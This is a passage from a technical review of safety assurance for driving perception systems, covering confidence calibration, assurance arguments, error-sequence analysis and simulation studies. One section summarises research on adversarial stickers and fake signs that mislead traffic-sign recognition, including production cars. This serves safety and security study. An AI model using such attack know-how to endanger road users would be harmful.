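| False negative | Poor generalisation | Incomplete specification; limited human oversight | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| Incorrect classification | Unreliable confidence values | Uncalibrated softmax values | Temperature scaling | None listed |
| False positive | Poor generalisation | Distributional shift | None listed | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |

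In the first row, the network misses a pedestrian because its developers did not specify or supervise enough of the relevant cases. They can balance the training set and measure how much of the operational design domain it covers. Coverage is an indirect measure of what the network can handle, since a dataset may include rainy nights that the network has not learned to handle. If the network reports nothing during operation, post-processing has little information for correcting the error, so it needs another source, such as radar.

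False positives are easier to correct than missed pedestrians, because a plausibility check can reject a false detection. Burton therefore suggests tuning the network to miss fewer people, even if it produces more false positives, and removing those in post-processing. This works only if post-processing does not also remove real pedestrians.

The second row concerns confidence. A detector is well calibrated if, among all the objects it reports with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% are really there. Softmax values often fail this test. Temperature scaling divides each class score z by a constant T before the softmax step:

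pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

With scores of 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "background", the network's confidence in a pedestrian is 95% at temperature T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. "Pedestrian" remains the higher-scoring class at any positive T, so temperature scaling does not correct a wrong classification. It helps when a later component uses the confidence value, for example to decide whether to slow down.

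The third row covers changes in the world since training. For example, the network might mistake a new type of life-sized advertising figure for a pedestrian. Developers could not have collected images of the figure beforehand, which may be why the table lists no design-time measure. The remaining option is to detect unfamiliar inputs during operation. Burton proposes diagnostic coverage as the metric for this too, although testing it requires examples of the inputs that developers failed to foresee.

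### From component evidence to a safe system

Burton's last formula combines the categories. Engineers identify several relevant properties of the network, such as robustness to noise. Each property k has a validation target VTₖ, and the operation-time measures for the corresponding errors have a required diagnostic coverage DCₖ. If the tests meet every VTₖ and every DCₖ, the engineers infer that 1 − λ ≥ AC. The inference is inductive, so the test results can support the conclusion without guaranteeing it. Burton calls it a "leap of faith" and wants it to be as small as possible.

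As with the failure rates in the rain example, diagnostic coverage can be measured correctly on test data and still be wrong for the road. Suppose the failure rates in that example describe the network alone, and a comparison with radar catches 95% of its misses in dry weather but only 60% in rain. On the test data, where rain is scarce, the comparison catches 83% of all misses. An engineer who has already corrected the network's miss rate to 2.8% might apply the 83% and expect 0.48% of inputs to end in failure. The actual rate would be 0.84%, because most misses on the road occur in rain, where the comparison catches a smaller share of them.

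Engineers also cannot directly observe during development whether a detector will prevent hazardous actions, so they test properties such as recall and argue that these are good substitutes. In *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, Gauerhof warns against relying on benchmark rankings to judge safety. The top-ranked detector may still not be good enough, and one with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

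Burton and Benjamin Herd later examined these doubts in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). They use the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the estimated and actual failure rates. Confidence intervals can express the part of this gap that comes from a limited number of tests, but not whether the evidence is complete or whether the developers understand the problem well enough to know what to test.

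For a pedestrian detector, the second kind of doubt concerns the definition of "pedestrian". Developers can describe what a pedestrian looks like but may not know which characteristics they have left out, and adding images chosen using the same description would repeat the omission. Burton and Herd suggest changing the task so that the car detects every obstacle, human or not, and restricting the environment in which it operates. They also recommend continuing to collect observations after release. They conclude that the statistical part of a safety argument rests on qualitative assumptions.

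A year later, the same two researchers tried to put numbers on some of this uncertainty. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, trained a network to recognise German traffic signs and tested it on 480 images of construction signs. It recognised 470, a recall of 98%. They represented the result in Subjective Logic, a formalism that divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures,

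belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The uncertainty in the recall shrinks as the evidence grows. For the 480 signs, the 95% interval ran from 95.6% to 99.1%, and its lower end was proposed as a more cautious estimate. The next step discounted the result for errors in the network's confidence values, which lowered the cautious estimate to 94%. The last step varied the assumed share of the operational design domain that the dataset covered. The lower end of the interval was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage.

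These figures show how sensitive a recall of 98% is to doubts about the data behind it, but they are not proven limits on the network's performance. Herd and Burton's discounting rule uses one measurement as a degree of trust in another, and they say that further experiments must show how well the resulting ranges reflect the actual statistical uncertainty.

Another extension deals with the inputs that the original contract ignores. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, apply the law of total probability to the assumptions themselves:

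P(G) = P(G | A) × P(A) + P(G | not A) × P(not A).

The second term represents the system's resilience, its ability to remain safe when an assumption fails, for instance by detecting that the weather exceeds its limits and shutting down. In a hypothetical example, the assumptions hold for 99% of inputs, and the system meets its guarantees on 99.9% of those inputs but only 60% of the rest. It fails on about 0.5% of inputs overall, and four-fifths of these failures come from the 1% of inputs that the original contract leaves out. Improving the detector under its intended conditions would barely affect those failures.

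Such calculations start from evidence about the component and work up to the system, whereas Pai starts from an acceptable risk for an aircraft and derives a requirement for a single image. The example is a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A missing warning is a minor hazard, so its probability must not exceed one in a thousand per flight hour. An earlier safety analysis allotted missed signs a share of 4 in 10,000 per flight. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 per sign because an aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight.

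Post-processing examines 12 consecutive outputs and confirms a sign once enough of them contain a detection. Pai uses this rule to derive how often the network is allowed to miss the sign in a single image. The target therefore follows from the hazard, whereas Burton leaves the parameters blank for the engineer to set. But Pai notes that current aviation guidance does not explain how to derive such metrics from a safety objective. The aircraft example is also much more confined than a city street, with one type of sign, a known maximum speed and a pilot who is already watching.

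Evidence can also accumulate while a system is in use. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) begin with a construction-cone detector that found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in testing, a recall of 95.66%. In a driving simulator, they measure the share of cones within a set distance that the detector misses in each frame. Confidence in the safety argument rises gradually while this share stays below a threshold and drops immediately otherwise.

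The method departs from ordinary statistical updating by design. Adding one more miss to the test results would lower recall only from 95.66% to 95.62%, too small a change to alert anyone. The immediate penalty makes the method responsive, but the resulting confidence value is no longer a plain estimate of the failure rate. The simulator also supplies the true position of every cone. A car on the road has no such record of what it missed and would need another source, such as a second sensor or later human labelling, to discover its false negatives.

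## Stop signs with adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, such as a sticker on a road sign, that someone has designed to make a network err. Rain, fog and unfamiliar signs also trigger errors, but nobody intends them to. A human driver still recognises a stop sign with a patch on it.

Abrecht and colleagues trace this case through the usual chain from safety concern to hazardous behaviour. The safety concern is brittleness, one of the fourteen on the Bosch list, which means that a change to an image can change the network's output even when the image's meaning stays the same. The resulting functional insufficiency is that the sign detector is too sensitive to certain small changes in its input. The patch is the triggering condition, the missed sign is the output insufficiency, and the car's failure to stop is the hazardous behaviour. Brittleness also appears without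 an attacker. For example, a detector may lose and regain the same object over a few nearly identical video frames.

### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. Developers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. Early explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

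A linear function multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score. If someone changes the inputs by small amounts ηᵢ, the new score is

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + ηᵢ) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ wᵢηᵢ.

If no input may change by more than ε, the score falls furthest when every input moves by the full ε in the direction that lowers the score. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total drop is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each change stays the same.

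In a hypothetical example, a greyscale image has 100 × 100 = 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, the weights have an average magnitude of 0.1, and no pixel may change by more than 0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the "stop sign" score, each lowers it by about 0.001 on average, and together they lower it by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10. A score of 4 therefore falls to −6, and the probability given by the logistic function falls from 98.2% to 0.2%.

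Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less, because about half the changes raise it and half lower it. If the weights are similar in size, the typical net effect is εm√n = 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1, a hundredth of the deliberate change. A noisy image would still get a probability of about 98%. A detector can therefore tolerate a lot of sensor noise and still be vulnerable to a patch.

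Goodfellow and colleagues found the same contrast with handwritten digits. Deliberate changes that were visible but left the digits readable to people caused a deep network to misclassify 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on such altered digits lowered the error rate to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same strength left it between 86% and 91%.

A patch changes a small part of the image by a larger amount, but its effect on the score is calculated the same way. In the invented example, changing 400 of the 10,000 pixels by 0.25 each also lowers the score by 0.25 × 0.1 × 400 = 10. This calculation shows why such patches are possible, but it can't be used to predict how often one will succeed, because real networks are only partly linear and a printed patch has to work as the viewing distance and angle change.

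Researchers still disagree about the underlying cause of adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and a change aimed at one disturbs others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows that this overlap is enough to create the vulnerability in small artificial networks. The evidence from realistic networks is more indirect, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a formula for the attack does not by itself show that overlap is the cause.

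The cause affects the choice of remedy. If the cause is linearity or overlapping features, it belongs to the design class of ISO/PAS 8800, and collecting more ordinary photographs of stop signs may help little. Adversarial training adds deliberately altered images to the training data, but Abrecht and colleagues note that it can worsen performance on normal images or reduce robustness to some other kinds of disturbance.

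### From research classifiers to production cars

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports an early physical experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier they had trained on a library of sign images misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. According to Fleet Management Weekly's *Researchers Show Simple Stickers Trick Self Driving Cars* (2017), the researchers warned that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars".

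A classifier names the sign in an image, but a car needs a detector that first finds the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply to work from earlier that year, reported that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. Other researchers soon found patterns that did, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

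*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented in February 2025, was the first larger test of production cars. The results described above had not established how vulnerable such cars were in general. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, giving five functions to attack. They reproduced three published methods for hiding a sign and optimised the patches for each method on two publicly available networks, giving 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations of function, method and network.

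They drove each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, in bright afternoon sun. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. With patches, the attack failed on every run for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded on every run for the other two. Both successes were against the stop-sign recognition of the same car, and neither attack worked on that car's speed-limit recognition. The overall attack success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original studies had reported an average of 51.6% against networks for which the patches were not made.

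Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. The test therefore covers the chain only up to the output of the sign-recognition system and does not show whether any car would have run a stop sign. Three runs at walking pace in similar light are also weak evidence of how the patch would perform in other conditions. Still, the patch worked in all three runs, so a manufacturer can hardly dismiss it. The researchers reported their findings to all four manufacturers and did not publish which car was vulnerable.

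### Between the network and the brakes

The low success rate may be partly because many cars keep detected signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from frame to frame, typically retains an object for three seconds at most.

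To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work throughout the approach, because a single successful detection is enough for the car to store the sign. To make the car register a sign that does not exist, a fake has to work only once. If the approach contains m stretches in which the car could store a sign, and an attack works in each with probability x, then

P(hiding succeeds) = xᵐ,
P(faking succeeds) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

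With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%, even though both attacks have the same 50% success rate when averaged over the frames. These formulas treat the stretches as independent, but the same patch in the same light may well succeed or fail several times in a row, so the real difference may be smaller.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of the first formula to measured results. A patch made with the 2017 sticker method hid a stop sign from its target network in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The patch's average success rate was 56.8%, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car with memory was 6.6%.

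Memory alone cannot explain the results, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car that two patches fooled had it. Four cars are too few to establish a pattern, but differences between the manufacturers' networks, which are not public, probably matter too. Maps are an unlikely explanation, since no map would have included temporary signs on a car park roof.

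Memory also makes the opposite error more likely. UC Irvine (2025) quoted Ningfei Wang as saying that memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected". In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested fakes on two production cars. They placed images resembling ordinary posters or graffiti ahead of the car or to one side, and drove past ten times in each scenario. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that was not there.

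Here the output insufficiency is a false positive, and the hazardous behaviour would be sudden braking in fast traffic. Ma and colleagues tested the step from false positive to braking only in simulation, with a fake stop sign. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs, but never for any of three older fakes. They attribute the difference mainly to range. In a separate outdoor comparison, a detector recognised one of the older fakes only from about 15 metres, but the new one from as far as 30 metres, which gives the driving software more time to respond.

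An attack can also fail after the network has made its error. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues that before claiming an effect on the vehicle, researchers should include tracking, planning and control, and test in a closed loop, where the car's movement changes what its camera records next. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), where pedestrians carried the patches, the network often produced a stop-sign detection but the vehicle still did not stop. The paper leaves the reason for future work. According to *AD²* (2026), closed-loop tests remain rare in research on attacks.

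Other recent experiments used real signs but research networks. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), an infrared display in front of a speed limit sign misled classifiers at most of the tested distances. The classifiers read the sign correctly every time when the display's lights were off, so someone inspecting the road might find nothing wrong. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested whether training networks with the help of a vision-language model defends against patches, using photographs of a patched speed limit sign from four distances. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained with the defence did so in 12. The attackers did not adapt their patches to the defence.

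Defences can also create new errors. Ma and colleagues tried a filter that removes suspicious regions from the image. It lowered the success rate of their fakes to 44%, but the network then detected only 4% of genuine signs, so the filter would make a car miss more stop signs than an attacker plausibly could.

### Hazard and threat ratings for five limitations

A manufacturer has to weigh the seriousness of such an attack against that of other weaknesses. Pavlitska et al. combine two procedures that car companies normally carry out separately. Hazard analysis and risk assessment, from ISO 26262, rates how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well somebody could still control the car. Threat analysis and risk assessment, from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, assesses what an attacker could achieve and how feasible the attack is.

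They apply both to the camera perception of a car at Level 3 or above and to five limitations of deep networks:

| Limitation | Example as a hazard | Example as a threat | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The network misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in the car's path | High |
| Efficiency | Late output delays braking or steering | Flickering lights slow the network down | Medium |
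| Explainability | Developers cannot find a failure mode | An induced error goes unnoticed because nobody can trace it | Medium |
| Plausibility | A false obstacle causes a wrong manoeuvre | Someone inserts an object with an unrealistic shape | Medium |
| Robustness | A manipulated input causes a crash | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network report an empty road | High |

Pavlitska et al. rate poor generalization and poor robustness as serious for both safety and security. The two ratings differ most clearly for plausibility, the network's ability to avoid physically absurd outputs such as pedestrians floating in mid-air. They consider the safety impact of such outputs relatively low, partly because a driver may be able to regain control. They rate the security risk higher because an attacker can produce these outputs on purpose, although they expect monitoring to catch many of them. The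 ratings differ similarly for explainability, because a lack of it does not directly cause a crash but can help an attacker escape detection.

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgment, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. The two procedures also use different scales, so the ratings can only roughly show whether a limitation poses more of a security risk than a safety risk. The table is more useful for finding weaknesses that one team would overlook. For example, a safety team might give implausible outputs a low priority without knowing that the security team thinks an attacker could exploit them.

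### Whether an attack is a triggering condition

The robustness row contains an attack on both sides, but the hazard analysis measures its likelihood by how often the situation arises, and the threat analysis by how feasible the attack is. This difference is central to a dispute over whether a deliberate patch counts as a "triggering condition".

Abrecht and colleagues argue that error analysis should include attacks, because a patch sets off the same chain of events as any other trigger. Some remedies, such as combining several sensors, can also help against both natural disturbances and attacks, though a second sensor helps with a stop sign only if it can identify the sign. An engineer who left attacks out would therefore have an incomplete picture of what the network's brittleness can cause.

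Besides ISO 21448's exclusion of cybersecurity, there is another argument against treating adversarial patches as triggering conditions. The failure rates in the pedestrian example depend on how often each condition occurs on the road, and an attacker's choices have no natural frequency. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as "unlikely to occur naturally", so a calculation based on ordinary driving would give them almost no weight.

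Suppose a fleet of identical cars passes 10 million stop signs a day, none of them patched. Then someone puts a patch on a sign that 5,000 of the cars pass daily, and it makes them miss the sign on one pass in five. The fleet now misses 1,000 more stop signs a day, and no one could have predicted this from records of past driving. If the manufacturer blocks that pattern, the attacker can try another, whereas natural triggering conditions such as rain do not adapt to countermeasures.

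The boundary between natural and deliberate triggers is sometimes blurred. In September 2026, Automotive Testing Technology International reported on AdvWT, a system from two South Korean universities that generates realistic wear on traffic signs and searches for the damage most likely to mislead a network. Its printed signs fooled a research classifier, and 32 participants rated the generated damage nearly as natural as real damage. Weather could produce similar damage without an attacker. Training on the generated signs also improved recognition of signs with real damage, which supports studying both kinds of trigger together.

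The two answers conflict only if a triggering condition must have a frequency. Engineers can include the patch when they trace how an error arises and leave it out when they calculate a failure rate for ordinary driving. They can also measure how often the car fails once a particular patch is present, and use the threat analysis to judge how feasible it is for someone to place one. The 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured is such a conditional rate. It applies to three hiding methods published by 2022, and an attacker could use a newer one.

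## Errors that repeat: from one missed frame to a collision

Brief detection errors are often harmless, whether or not an attacker causes them. If a detector that processes ten frames a second misses a stopped vehicle in one frame, the car loses a tenth of a second of braking and can make up for it by braking slightly harder. If the detector misses the vehicle in thirty frames in a row, even full braking may be too late to prevent a collision.

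An error rate per frame does not show this difference. Suppose that two detectors each miss a stopped vehicle in 5% of frames, and that each approach to such a vehicle lasts 150 frames. The first detector's misses are independent. The second detector misses the vehicle in every frame of one approach in 20, perhaps because its training data lacked that type of trailer, and detects it in every frame of the others. The first detector misses at least 19 frames in only about one of every 5,000 approaches, compared with one of every 20 for the second.

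### Error sequences and patterns

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds time to the causal chain of ISO 21448. In STEAM, an error has a magnitude, such as how many metres a distance estimate is off by, and belongs to an error sequence, the series of errors a component makes during a scenario. An error pattern is a rule that covers many sequences. For example, "at least 19 missed detections in 150 frames" covers both one long gap and many short ones. Patterns of hazardous behaviour describe the vehicle in the same way, for instance by how long it fails to brake.

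Engineers can measure a perception error against what was actually on the road, but prediction and planning have no such reference. A prediction is wrong if it leaves out a plausible future, such as another car turning. Engineers judge a plan by how far it departs from the desired driving policy.

STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by two properties. For a camera-based car that fails to brake, the sorting looks like this:

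| | Affects whether the behaviour leads to harm | Does not affect this |
|---|---|---|
| **Affects the sensor input** | A stopped vehicle in the lane | The vehicle's colour |
| **Does not affect the sensor input** | Road friction | Irrelevant to the analysis |

Triggering conditions always belong in the top row, but not every entry in that row is a trigger. For example, the vehicle's colour may be unrelated to a particular miss. Sorting the conditions this way saves work because engineers can study the consequences of not braking using only the left column and add the remaining sensor conditions later.

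### Working backwards from a collision

The accompanying method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), starts with a simple model of the driving scenario that contains no perception at all. In the main example, a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It brakes gently, at 1 m/s², and stops after 15 seconds with 5 metres to spare. At speed v and distance d from the vehicle, the braking it needs is

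b = v² / (2(d − 5)),

and the most it can manage is 8 m/s².

Czarnecki and Kuwajima then interrupt the braking. They assume the worst case, in which the car accelerates at 1 m/s² during the interruption unless it is already at 15 m/s. The shortest interruption that can end in contact lasts 1.97 seconds. This figure follows from the distances involved. If the interruption begins at speed v and lasts τ seconds, the car covers vτ + τ²/2 metres, reaches speed v + τ, and then needs (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop under full braking. It just touches the vehicle if

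vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16 = v²/2 + 5,

where the right side is the distance to the vehicle when the interruption begins. The smallest τ that solves this equation is 1.97 seconds, at a speed of about 2.5 m/s and a distance of about 8 metres. At the start of the approach, by contrast, the car could go without braking for about 6.9 seconds and still stop in time.

Longer interruptions can cause faster impacts. Interruptions of up to 2.29 seconds can cause impacts of at most 5.3 m/s, in the lowest of four severity classes, while those of more than 3.57 seconds can cause impacts above 10.3 m/s, in the highest class. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state a theorem, without proof, that several separate interruptions are never worse than a single well-timed one of the same total length. In their example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, but a single interruption of 2.39 seconds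 can cause the same impact speed.

Errors in how hard the car brakes have smaller effects here. If the car always brakes 14% less than it should, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because it keeps recalculating the braking it needs. Even with a 50% shortfall, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, which is within the 5-metre gap.

Engineers next add the car's components to the model and work backwards through them. For each component, they look for the weakest precondition, which is the broadest set of inputs that would produce the dangerous output. This is easy for the planning software, which fails to brake in exactly those frames in which the tracker reports no vehicle. At ten frames a second, 1.97 seconds corresponds to 19 frames.

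The tracker is harder to analyse because it bridges short gaps and drops an object only after several consecutive misses. But it never adds misses, so 19 frames without a tracked vehicle require at least 19 missed detections. A detector that misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames therefore cannot cause this collision. More misses do not always cause one, since 60 evenly spread misses might have no effect, so the resulting pattern is deliberately too broad. It also assumes accurate distances and no reaction delay.

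A fault tree links the patterns. Some of its arrows stand for causes, and others only for logical implication, where engineers have replaced an exact pattern with a broader one. A second branch covers a car that underestimates its own speed and so brakes too gently. Because the required braking depends on v², a speed estimate that is 7% too low reduces braking by about 14%. If the two kinds of error are rare and independent,

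P(hazardous braking) ≈ P(hazardous misses) + P(excessive speed error).

### From patterns to limits on error rates

The fault tree lets engineers turn an acceptance criterion for the vehicle into a limit for the detector. Suppose the criterion allows one collision of this kind per 10 million kilometres, and the car approaches a stationary vehicle once every 100 kilometres. The car then makes 100,000 approaches over that distance, and the hazardous pattern may occur in at most one of them. This limit is cautious because it assumes that every occurrence of the pattern causes a collision.

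The backward analysis stops at the detector, since nobody can specify all the images on which a deep network would fail. Engineers have to estimate from test data how often the pattern occurs, separately for different vehicles, road layouts and weather. To show with 95% confidence that it occurs in at most one in 100,000 approaches, they would need about 300,000 independent approaches without a single occurrence. Extra frames from the same approach would not reduce the number of approaches needed.

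Engineers following ISO 21448 are expected to identify triggering conditions, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima think this may be neither feasible nor necessary for assuring safety. A trigger may be hard to describe, and proving that it caused a miss might require a second image that differs only in that trigger. They argue that measured rates for each category of conditions are enough. But these rates are averages, so they can hide a dangerous combination within a category, as with the rainy nights in the pedestrian example. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also accept that knowing the trigger can help developers fix the weakness.

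They checked the method on WISE-ADS, a complete driving system running in a detailed simulator. After they adjusted the model to the system's delays and braking, it predicted that 16 missed frames would be safe: 7 that the car could tolerate and 9 that the tracker would bridge. They then ran the simulation 100 times for each gap length, deleting detections at the worst moment. No runs ended in a collision with 23 missed frames, 17% did with 24, and all did with 27. The model's prediction was too low mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the gap than the model assumed.

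Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore propose limiting the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames, the time this car needs to stop. This allows more misses than the model's own limit, but the evidence that the extra misses are safe is weaker. With no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate at 23 misses could still be as high as 3%. The simulations also tested only consecutive misses, so the claim that scattered misses are no worse rests on the model.

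The tolerable gap can be much shorter in other traffic. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and collisions followed in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the control software treated it as a new object, so part of the problem arose after perception had recovered. There were fewer collisions in stop-and-go traffic, but the car came within a metre of another vehicle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

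MoSAFE needs components that exchange information people can interpret, such as a list of objects with distances. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say it does not suit systems made mainly of neural networks, whose internal signals people cannot interpret in this way.

### Searching for missed obstacles in Apollo

Where a system is too complex to model, engineers can run it in a simulator and search for errors that matter. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) did this with Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving system. Their tool, SimsV, starts with ten simple street scenes and repeatedly changes them by adding, removing, swapping, moving or turning obstacles or altering their speed. In one version of the search, SimsV keeps a changed scene for further changes if it activates parts of the detection networks that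 were previously inactive. In another, it keeps the scene if Apollo misses more obstacles.

Pham and colleagues ran 1,200 scenes for five seconds each, some with only a camera or only a laser scanner and some with both. Even with both sensors, the search guided by network activity found many weaknesses. In the median scene, Apollo detected cars in 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%. They then selected scenes with many errors close to the car's path and ran them for up to 45 seconds.

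The paper reports that 11 of the 1,200 scenes ended badly, although the cases it lists add up to 13: eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four failures to reach the destination. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often Apollo fails, because the search favoured difficult scenes, which raises the number, and most scenes may have ended too early for a collision to develop, which would lower it.

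In one collision, Apollo turned left into a deer that it did not detect at any point during the turn. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, the car did not crash. The persistent false negative explains this collision almost by itself.

Another collision depended on the timing of the errors. Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that accounted for the person, then lost the detection for a few frames and planned a new path that did not. In the four seconds before the crash, it detected the pedestrian in only 45% of frames. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, too late for the car to stop.

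Planning also contributed. Apollo sometimes chose a path so close to a pedestrian that a small deviation could cause a collision even when detection worked. In the four scenes where it missed its destination, Apollo detected a pedestrian late but slowed down in time. It then followed the person instead of waiting, and ended up in the wrong lane or, in one case, on the pavement. Better detection or better planning might have prevented these outcomes. Pham and colleagues conclude that the cause was often a chain of failures. Radar might have caught some of the pedestrians Apollo missed, but their simulator could not supply radar data.

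### Injecting six kinds of false perception

SimsV has to find perception errors before it can study their effects. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2026) instead inserts errors directly into the information that perception passes to the control software. The paper calls these errors hallucinations, whatever their cause. In its simulation, a car must cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five cars with right of way approach from the left. The control software looks for a gap in the traffic and adjusts the car's speed to reach it.

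They compared 8,695 normal runs with 9,661 runs that had error injection switched on. Injection raised the odds of a collision to 3.09 times the normal odds, which were only about 1 in 100, so most runs still ended safely. The effect varied with the type of error:

| Type of error | What the control software receives | Odds of a collision relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | No report of one of the crossing cars | 5.20 |
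| Blind region | No report of any car within a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Positions rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Latency | Information about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.81 |
| Linear drift | Distances that are all wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Effects also varied within a single error type. A rotation of 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but rotations to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.6 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.3 seconds made no significant difference. Hiding or inventing the first crossing car raised the odds sixfold, while doing so with the third lowered them to about a quarter of normal. These differences probably depend on the layout of this intersection, so the ranking in the table may not hold elsewhere.

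The experiment also compared intermittent errors, which the software switched on or off at random about 70 times a second, with permanent ones, which lasted for a whole run. Permanent errors raised the odds of a collision to 3.86 times normal and intermittent ones to 2.34 times. These figures understate the contrast because the software decided only once per run whether to activate a permanent error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. On average, only about 18% of the "permanent" runs should have contained an error, yet that group had more collisions than the intermittent group, in which nearly every run contained errors.

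The same design casts doubt on another result. Nascimento and colleagues report that the average minimum distance to other cars was 8.62 metres in normal runs and 1.73 metres less in the permanent group. If 18% of the runs in that group contained an error, the average could fall by only about 1.57 metres, even if the distance were zero in every run with an error. So something besides the injected errors must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results do not have this problem, because the odds stayed close to normal when the activation probability was 1% or 5%.

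### How often real detectors make such errors

These simulations help estimate the chance of a collision once a dangerous error pattern occurs. To estimate risk on the road, engineers also need to know how often triggering conditions such as glare, rain or an unfamiliar object produce that pattern in a real detector. None of the simulations measures this, because Czarnecki and Kuwajima deleted detections at the worst possible moment, Pham and colleagues searched for scenes that Apollo handled badly, and Nascimento and colleagues chose their own error probabilities.

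In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three detection systems on two public datasets of recorded driving and followed each error over time. For a missed object, they calculated the hardest braking the car would have needed to avoid it. For a phantom object, they calculated the total speed the car would have lost, which is the average braking multiplied by its duration. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error.

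Duration again changed the ranking. A phantom that lasted 12 seconds and required braking of about 1.5 m/s² scored a speed loss of 17.5 m/s. Another that lasted only 1.5 seconds but required 6.4 m/s² scored 9.5 m/s. Counting errors can therefore favour the system that causes more unnecessary braking. On one dataset, the detection system CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239) but a third less unnecessary braking in total.

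The true share of critical errors could be higher or lower than calculated. The calculation ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars that looked critical on that dataset were not in the recording car's path. The data were also recorded, so a detector's errors could not change how the car drove. One detector missed a vehicle in the recording car's own lane for about 16 seconds, yet the braking needed never exceeded 2.4 m/s² because the recording car slowed down and stopped behind the vehicle anyway. A car that relied on that detector might have kept going. Kaul and colleagues also did not sort the errors by triggering condition.

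## A two-sensor perception system modelled as a causal network

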